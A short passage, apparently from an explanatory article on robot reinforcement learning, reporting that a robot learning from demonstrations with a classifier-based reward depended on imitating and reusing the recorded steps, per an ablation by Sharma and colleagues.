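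The final frames were enough to define the task, but these gains also relied on the rest of each demonstration, which the robot needed to learn efficiently. It practised for 10 to 30 hours on each task, and throughout training it kept copying the demonstrated actions and reusing the recorded steps. When Sharma and colleagues removed the copying and extra reuse in simulation, learning with the classifier's reward became noticeably worse. Replacing that reward with the true one made much less difference.
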